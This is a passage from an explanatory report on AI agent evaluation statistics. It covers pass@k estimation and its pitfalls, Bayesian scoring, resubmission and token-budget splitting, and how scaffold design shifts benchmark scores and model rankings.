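C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the fraction is the share of these groups that contain only failures. With two successes in ten runs and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula gives 67.2%, and this method is too low on average. The estimate based on groups is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The matching estimate for the stricter measure is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

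An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Its estimated pass@10 is then zero, although the true value is about 40%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the usual standard error is also zero in this case, which makes the estimate look certain.

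### Equal averages, different benchmarks

The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which an agent has the same pass@1.

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

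Ten attempts solve nearly everything on the top benchmark and add nothing on the bottom one. Pass@k therefore depends on how the chance of success varies across tasks, which the average does not show. Putting the average of 50% into the formula would give 99.9% for all three benchmarks. Using the average this way overstates pass@k whenever the chances differ between tasks, and understates the chance that all k attempts succeed. The right procedure is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu recommend this, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k this way.

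For large k, further gains come almost entirely from tasks the agent has a very small chance of solving. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proved that how quickly pass@k approaches 100% depends on how the tasks' chances of success are distributed near zero. On the evenly spread benchmark, the share of tasks still unsolved is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves that share. If the agent has no chance of solving some tasks, pass@k levels off below 100%.

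Real models with similar averages can differ almost as much. Li and colleagues gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had nearly equal pass@1, at 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on 46.9% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 17.6%.

Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it had mixed results on about three quarters of them. It succeeded in roughly half of its attempts at those tasks, which is close to the top row of the table. Astra was nearer the bottom row, since it averaged only about 21% on the tasks it did not solve every time. A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised would probably prefer Astra, but Kimi K3 would benefit more from retries if the company could check the results.

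If Kimi K3 had the same 57.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.0015% of tasks instead of 17.6%.

Repeated attempts add little to a score when outcomes hardly vary. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the share of tasks GPT-6 Astra solved at least once in three attempts equalled the share it solved all three times, so retries added nothing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a wide gap between these two shares as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

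The choice of k can also change a comparison between models. Milletarì and Kundu reanalysed results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, before and after extra training on business tasks. The training raised pass@1 from about 52% to 61%. At five attempts, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 it had almost vanished. They interpret this to mean that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. This is plausible, but the original model's pass@20 was already 89%, which left little room for improvement.

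### Resubmission, feedback and splitting the budget

AISI's experiment on token budgets also measured what extra answers add. McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of runs whose first answer was correct with the share that contained a correct answer at any point. They then calculated the effect of splitting one long run's token budget across ten shorter runs. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over six models.

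| Benchmark | Resubmission, overall | Without feedback | With feedback | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was about 24% when only the first answer counted, 42% when a correct answer anywhere in one long run counted, and 61% when a correct answer in any of ten short runs counted. The models and questions were the same in all three cases, and the long run had the same total token budget as the ten short runs combined.

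Feedback made the largest difference on this benchmark, where answers are short and an agent can quickly try another. Agents kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions there, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback also clearly raised eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

The gains without feedback still depend on the grader, because a run counted as a success even if the agent replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where the agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that found a correct solution kept it, so the gain of 12.7 points there is good evidence that agents can improve their own code without outside help.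 In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps when a task needs little work but the agent's answers vary. If an agent needs 50,000 tokens for a question and has a 30% chance of answering it correctly, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If a coding task needs 4 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will all fail, while one run of 10 million may succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs began to outscore a single run with the same total budget at about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only at between 23 and 30 million tokens.

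Grading errors probably account for part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench. A language model grades the answers from 0 to 1, and AISI compared its scores with those of two stronger models. By that comparison, the grader scored about 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and about 18% more than 0.2 too low. Overrated answers raise pass@10 more than underrated answers lower it, because pass@10 depends on the best of ten scores. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, but that is true only of an average. The problem is much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

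On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The benefit of resubmission fell with newer models mainly on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, hardly changed on SWE-Bench Pro and rose on HealthBench. With only six models, even the strongest trend for splitting the budget would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

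Part of the decline may be arithmetic, since a newer model that solves more tasks in one run has fewer left to solve in a second. Longer runs also give a capable agent time to notice and correct its mistakes, which may reduce the value of starting again.

### Who can use the extra attempts?

The main argument for pass@k is that it shows which tasks a model can complete at all. If an agent writes a working exploit once in ten attempts, its 10% average understates the danger when an attacker can try again. An attacker can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, and may need only one success. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

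Reach is less meaningful when guessing is easy. Someone who picks at random among four possible answers has a pass@10 of 94%. Retries may also help an attacker less than the formula implies, for example if the first failed break-in alerts the defenders or if testing a laboratory procedure takes weeks.

For an ordinary user, the main problem with pass@k is that it assumes a perfect checker. Without a checker, picking one of ten answers at random gives the same success rate as a single attempt. A majority vote helps if the correct answer is the most common one. But if an agent gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

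When an agent relies on an imperfect checker, the answers it accepts are more often wrong on harder tasks. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent retries until an answer is accepted. If each attempt has probability p of being correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)). This share is 69% when p is 10%, but only 17% when p is 1%. With p at 1%, a benchmark with a perfect grader would report a pass@100 of 63%, although most of the answers the imperfect checker accepts would be wrong.

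Failed attempts can also do damage. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed records, for example by updating the wrong one. Their test setup discards those changes before the next attempt, but a business would have to find and reverse them. For such work, the chance that all k attempts succeed is the more relevant measure.

### The Bayesian alternative

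Pass@k is also a noisy way to rank models. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and an evaluator runs every task ten times. The standard error is about one percentage point for pass@1 but nearly five for pass@10, because ten runs of each task provide only one group of ten per task.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian estimate of the average chance of success instead. It starts from a prior that treats every chance between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. After c successes in n runs of task i, the estimated chance is:

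mᵢ = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

An agent that fails ten times out of ten gets an estimate of 8.3%, and there is a 95% probability that its true chance is below 24%. For N tasks, the score is the average of the mᵢ, with this standard error:

σ = (1/N) × √[Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (n + 3)]

The sum runs over all the tasks. On a benchmark with many tasks, the score plus or minus 1.96σ gives an approximate 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true average with 95% probability if the prior is right. To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The method handles partial credit and can use results from an older version of a model as the prior, but too many old results can delay the discovery that a ranking has changed.

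Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four mathematics contests with 11 model configurations and 80 runs per question. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking reached its final order after about 27 runs on average, compared with about 49 for the best version of pass@k. On another, the figures were 44 and 70.

The design of this comparison favours the Bayesian method. With the standard prior, the method ranks models in exactly the same order as average accuracy, and the researchers used average accuracy over all 80 runs as the correct ranking. The result shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to identify the model with the higher pass@1, but a different order at pass@8 may be correct for someone who can make eight attempts. The researchers also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one.

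The intervals are still useful, because small differences take many runs to establish. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs per question ranked the models correctly only 84% of the time. Raising that to about 95% took 199 runs per question, or nearly 6,000 runs for each model.

The standard prior can give misleading scores on very hard benchmarks. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the Bayesian score is 8.3%, with an interval of about 6.8% to 9.8%. An agent with a true average that high would almost never fail 1,000 times in a row. The score is too high because the prior sets the average chance of success at 50% for each task separately, so failures on other tasks do not lower it. Hariri and colleagues also provide a version centred on the observed average, which gives 0% with a standard error of 0.9 points.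 This version is more sensible for tests of rare or dangerous abilities.

Both versions measure uncertainty about the tasks in the benchmark, and this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. Predicting performance on similar new tasks is harder, because the benchmark might contain unusually easy or hard ones. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score for that purpose:

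variance = (1/N) × [variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / n]

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have understated it as 2.5 points. Even with unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks, the standard error would remain at about 7 points, so reducing it further would require more tasks.

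## How much does the score change when only the scaffold changes?

In studies from 2026, changing only the scaffold has had effects ranging from no detectable change in score to a difference of more than 60 points. The largest differences arise when a scaffold loses information that the task requires or fails to report an error to the model. Well-built general-purpose scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other on coding tasks, but some model-scaffold pairings score much higher or lower than the rest.

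### Four kinds of scaffold

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, identifies 12 dimensions on which scaffolds differ. Four common designs would handle the leap-year fault from the earlier example differently.

That example used a simple act-and-observe loop, often called ReAct. The model requests one action, such as a search for the word "leap", and sees the result before choosing the next.

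A planner-then-executor scaffold first calls the model without tools to write a plan. The plan might be to find the faulty validator, write a failing test, correct the rule and run all the tests. The scaffold then puts the plan into a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools.

In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles in turn. The planner lists the next steps, the actor edits the validator and submits it, and the rater accepts the result or gives a reason to continue. If the rater finds that the new code accepts the nonexistent date 29 February 1900, the planner revises the plan. METR's Triframe scaffold has similar roles but uses them before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actor calls propose actions, several rater calls compare them, and the scaffold carries out only the best-rated one.

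Commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code combine a main loop with long instructions, to-do lists, specialised file tools and compaction. The main agent can also start subagents. For example, in one step it might send one to find every place where the library reads a date, and get back a short summary. OpenAI's Codex is closer to a simple loop, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.

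### A 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared the first three designs on a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the predictions before collecting data, then ran five models in each scaffold on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. With three attempts per question, the full design had 6,255 runs.

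The table shows the Level 2 results. The first four columns of figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault, and the last column counts all failed runs as wrong answers.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor | Largest gap in points | Gap with failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 14.0 |
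| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 leaves out failed runs, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them for Anthropic's models. The main cause was an error code from Anthropic's web-fetching service that the client software could not read, which affected only the two structured scaffolds. Opus 4.7 lost 46 of its 258 planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2 to errors of all kinds. If none of them would have succeeded, the gap is 14 points. If half would have, it is about 23, and if all would have, about 32. The gap is therefore large under any assumption about the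 failed runs.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. The ReAct baseline had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7's gap combines the effects of the loop and the tools. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus 4.7's scores on them differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Better tools may therefore account for most of the 28 points.

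Some of the other gaps reflect the structure of the scaffold. With identical tools, Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher with a planner, actor and rater than with a planner and executor (95% interval 17 to 36), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower (4 to 19). A rater may help a weak model by sending wrong answers back, but the study does not test this.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, the score gap between scaffolds fell as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points in the same order, so Starace rejected the prediction. A statistical test found that the scaffold's effect differed between models.

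The rejection depends on including the ReAct baseline, which uses different tools. Between the two structured scaffolds alone, the Level 2 gaps are 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which fits the original prediction for Anthropic's models. Gemini only partly fits. Its 11-point gap is smaller than that of Haiku, a much weaker model, but larger than Sonnet's, even though Gemini scored higher than Sonnet in every scaffold. The study gives good evidence that scaffold effects differ between models, but little evidence that they grow with ability.

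All the models also ran with reasoning switched off to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A separate planning step may help a model less if it already plans in its own reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller at the effort levels most people use.

### METR's comparison with commercial scaffolds

Critics of METR's time horizons have suggested that its general-purpose scaffolds make models look weaker than they are in products designed for coding. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

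METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about even. Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in 14.5%, so the estimate favours Triframe, but not by enough to rule out chance. METR had also found no major improvement in earlier tests with other Claude and GPT models.

The token budget probably doesn't explain why Claude Code didn't outperform ReAct. Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its success rate in Claude Code was still rising near that limit, so METR repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

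Another possible reason is that people usually use these products interactively, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work for a user who was not there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, realised that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes, such as an instruction not to give up early, could improve the results moderately.

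The comparison is good evidence that the commercial scaffolds don't have a very large advantage, but it can't show that the scaffolds are equally good. Time horizons are imprecise, so METR could easily have missed a modest difference. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

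### Similar coding scores at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each, with a 15-minute limit per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
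| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, success rates differed across scaffolds by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks out of 50. But the scaffolds failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when the model was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of steps, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences might matter to a user who has to check the agent's work, even though the scores are almost equal.

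The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably an overestimate. With Qwen, Goose averaged about 18 turns per task and solved 48% of the tasks, but its reported token use works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold that sends its instructions, tool descriptions and history to the model at every turn would normally use far more. Goose's reported total may therefore leave out much of the repeated input, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode report tokens in the same way, and their token use differs 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax.

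A larger study found that changing the scaffold changed costs by up to about fourfold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest.

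Some of the tokens an agent uses come from the fixed text that its scaffold sends with every call, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the scaffold with the least fixed text doesn't always use the fewest tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because of its growing history.

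### Why two studies disagree about the scaffold's share

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.5% of the explained variation in scores to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. The study used a test system called Corral for more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions. The researchers estimated reasoning ability from separate test questions in each domain, using item response theory.

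The scaffold's share is small partly because the two scaffolds were very similar. Both were simple loops with the same tools, and they differed only in how the model expressed its actions. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, were much less alike.

The share of score variation that a scaffold accounts for depends on what else varies. Suppose one scaffold always scores five points higher than another. If one model scores 20% and 25% with the two scaffolds and a second model scores 80% and 85%, the scaffold accounts for less than 1% of the variation. If the second model instead scores 25% and 30%, the scaffold accounts for half, although its effect is still five points.

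Ríos-García and colleagues go too far in concluding that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' scientific reasoning, because they did not test planners, raters or specialised tools. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On routine workflows, one or two of these steps raised success above the baseline. On problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This supports the claim that simple guidance has limited benefit on those problems, but not that scaffolds in general matter little.

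*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using public results from HAL, the leaderboard that runs models in both specialised and general-purpose scaffolds. After accounting for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation than models did. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

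HAL's scaffolds differ far more than Corral's, so scaffolding's larger share is unsurprising. The method may also understate the model's contribution, because stronger models usually cost more and adjusting for price removes some of the difference between models. The hundredfold saving is relative to one general-purpose scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

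They also found that changing the scaffold can change how models rank. On GAIA, the rank correlation between two of HAL's scaffolds was only 0.17, so two randomly chosen models kept the same order about 58% of the time. Rankings were much more stable on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, a leaderboard may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for a different scaffold.

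### How much is chance?

Most scaffold comparisons run each combination only once, so they cannot separate a scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. To measure that variation, Liu and Han also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold. On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

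The scores themselves changed less, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. On the hard tasks, no two scaffolds had detectably different average scores across the seven models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, with four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

With 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. An evaluator with 445 tasks could detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Vats and Golev's largest difference, eight points on 50 tasks, is therefore compatible with either chance or a useful improvement.

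Chance can also make one scaffold look better than another in a larger study. On the first run of the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

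Small samples explain much of the disagreement over differences of a few points, but not the largest gaps between scaffolds. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a minimal scaffold. If 13% of outcomes changed between repeated runs, about eight tasks would change, some in each direction, so a net loss of 17 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

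### Missing tools and lost memory

A scaffold can make a task impossible by discarding a fact that the agent can't obtain again. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) isolated this effect with short artificial tasks. The agent saw a fact, did some routine work and then had to choose from ten options the action that matched the fact. One scaffold kept the full history, and another dropped the oldest turns.

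GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, succeeded in all 200 episodes with the full history. It also succeeded in all 200 when the scaffold dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When the model could not look it up, it succeeded in only 15, about as often as it would by guessing, which lowered its success rate by 92.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 200 successes when it could look the fact up and none when it could not.

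The experiment is designed so that the agent fails if it loses an essential fact it cannot recover. The more useful result is that dropping the same amount of history did not reduce success when the agent could recover the fact, although doing so took more tokens. This may help explain why coding scaffolds with different kinds of memory often score alike. A coding agent can recover much of what it forgets by reopening a file or rerunning a test. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent has to work out the rules, and it can look up its earlier conclusions only if the scaffold has kept them.

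Lencevicius also changed the ARC-AGI-3 setup one part at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The standard setup drops old turns but, unlike the Provider Adapter, invites the model to write notes for itself.

| What the scaffold keeps | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Recent turns, with an invitation to write notes (standard setup) | 9.2 |
| Summaries of old turns, with the invitation | 63.1 |
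| Summaries without the invitation | 36.3 |
| Summaries and the model's earlier reasoning, without the invitation (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries, while keeping the invitation to write notes, recovered 86% of the 63-point gap. This is fairly strong evidence that the standard score on these games was low mostly because of lost memory rather than a lack of ability. But Lencevicius chose games with a large published gap, so the average effect across all games is probably smaller.

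The separate contributions of notes and preserved reasoning are much less certain, because each score comes from only one counted run per game. In one game, two runs of the standard setup scored 58 and 18. In the same game, counting an earlier run of the third setup instead of its replacement would raise that setup's average from 36.3 to 49.7.

Errors that never reach the model can be as damaging as lost facts. PI's command line has no default time limit, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs on two benchmarks in which the agent's last command never returned. Kimi K3 failed an image-editing task this way. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, but there the command stopped after 300 seconds and returned an error. The model then identified the problem, found that the image was already complete and passed. The 34 runs may involve any of five models, so they probably explain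 only part of Opus 5's low score in PI.

Missing features do not always lower a scaffold's score. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent had no way to shorten a long history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on hard tasks exceeded the model's context limit. But the other scaffolds also failed most of those tasks. OpenCode's handling of long responses seems to have mattered more. It did not ask the model to continue after a response reached the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds with this model.

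### Does each model need its own scaffold?

A developer can train a model in its own scaffold and adjust both together, so the pair might outperform other combinations. Li and colleagues tested this by running five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. All agents used high reasoning effort. The table shows the success rates on Terminal-Bench 4.

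| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by eight points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. A developer's own scaffold did not reliably give its model the best score. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on the other two benchmarks, by 1.1 and 3.5 points, but trailed OpenHands on this one. Codex was never GPT-6 Astra's best scaffold. Only one run per task was counted, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

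Other studies also provide little evidence that models generally score higher in their developer's own scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' scaffolds with AISI's Inspect on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's scaffold than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. On Liu and Han's larger task set, Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests. No model had a higher single-attempt success rate in Codex, OpenHands or PI than in mini-SWE-agent.

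How well a scaffold suits a model seems to depend more on the model's habits than on who made the scaffold. PI has no default time limit for commands, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands, which protected it. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 often left out a required part of its edit commands, and 48 of its runs stopped because OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical errors. Kimi K3 did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing and was the model's best scaffold on all three benchmarks.

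Training can make a model more dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the same models without that training varied far less. How well a model fits a scaffold therefore explains some large gaps, but an evaluator cannot predict the fit from the names of the model and the scaffold.

### Difficulty and the ceiling

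Scaffolds may matter more on hard tasks because longer runs give an agent more chances to forget something or get stuck. But they can also appear to matter more because scores on easy tasks are already near the maximum.

ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash show how the ceiling can produce this pattern. On the first two levels of each game, the model cleared 83% of the levels it reached in the standard setup and 94% with the Provider Adapter. From level four onwards, it cleared 58% in the standard setup and 84% with the adapter. The gap grows from 11 to 26 percentage points, but only from about 1.2 to 1.3 in log-odds, so these runs give no clear evidence that the scaffold itself matters more on later levels.

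The ceiling may also explain part of the GAIA results. Across the three scaffolds, Opus 4.7 scored 81% to 84% at Level 1 and 56% to 84% at Level 2. If the planner-actor-rater scaffold had raised the log-odds by the same amount at both levels, the Level 1 score would have risen from 83% to about 95%, but it did not rise. An ordinary ceiling at 100% is therefore not enough to explain the result.

But the best Level 1 scores of Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were all between 83% and 85%. Some questions may be impossible to answer with the available tools, which would put the practical ceiling near 85%. Alternatively, Level 2 questions may have required more web searching, which the ReAct baseline made difficult.

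A comparison on coding tasks is also inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than two points higher on the 445 easier ones. The same change in log-odds would have raised the score on the easier tasks by about seven points, so the smaller room for improvement there explains only part of the difference. But the 14-point lead was the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so chance probably inflated it.

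Scaffold effects can also go undetected when tasks are very difficult. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Terminal-Bench 4 scores ranged only from 3% to 10%, or two to six tasks out of 63. If a scaffold doubled the model's chance of success on every task, the improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck on a benchmark of that size.

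## How can a model's ability be separated from its scaffold's contribution?

Suppose model A solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in scaffold 1, and model B solves 70% in scaffold 2. B's ten-point lead combines the difference between the models with the difference between the scaffolds, and both are unknown. The models could be equal and scaffold 2 ten points better, or B could be ten points worse than A and scaffold 2 twenty points better. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because more tasks or attempts with the same pairings, however many, would make both scores more precise without ruling out either explanation.

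A third result helps only if we assume that the change of scaffold affects both models equally. If A scores 65% in scaffold 2, the change adds five points to A's score. If it also adds five points to B's, then B would score 65% in scaffold 1 and is the better model by five points. Running B in scaffold 1 tests the assumption, and in this example B scores only 50%.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Gain from scaffold 2 |
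|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| B's lead | −10 points | 5 points | |

Scaffold 2 helps B more than A, enough to reverse the models' ranking. Averaged over both scaffolds, A leads by 2.5 points, although B led by ten in the original comparison. The interaction, which is the difference between the two models' gains from scaffold 2, is 15 points. Even this could be chance, because with four independent samples of 100 tasks, one for each score, its standard error would be almost ten points.

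Some interactions between models and scaffolds appear in percentage points but not in log-odds, because the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points near 0% or 100%. A ranking reversal appears on both scales, because converting between them changes the distances between scores but not their order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains this rule for psychology experiments.

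### Adding two abilities

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended the Rasch model by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

Under this formula, a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds of success on every task. Analysts can therefore predict results for model-scaffold pairs that nobody has run. They can also link leaderboards, which rarely list the same agent but often list the same model.

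The formula, fitted to four coding benchmarks together, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an ability of 3.33 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent an ability of −0.46. The average task in GSO, a benchmark of software optimization, has a difficulty of 2.91, so the model has a predicted 49% chance of solving such a task with mini-SWE-agent. Its predicted chance is 76% with Terminus KIRA, a scaffold that has an ability of 0.73 but does not appear in the GSO data.

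To test such predictions, Ge and colleagues held out model-scaffold pairs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. The AUC, which measures how well predictions separate successes from failures, was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predictions based only on each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839. A Rasch fit that included the held-out results scored 0.949 and 0.935.

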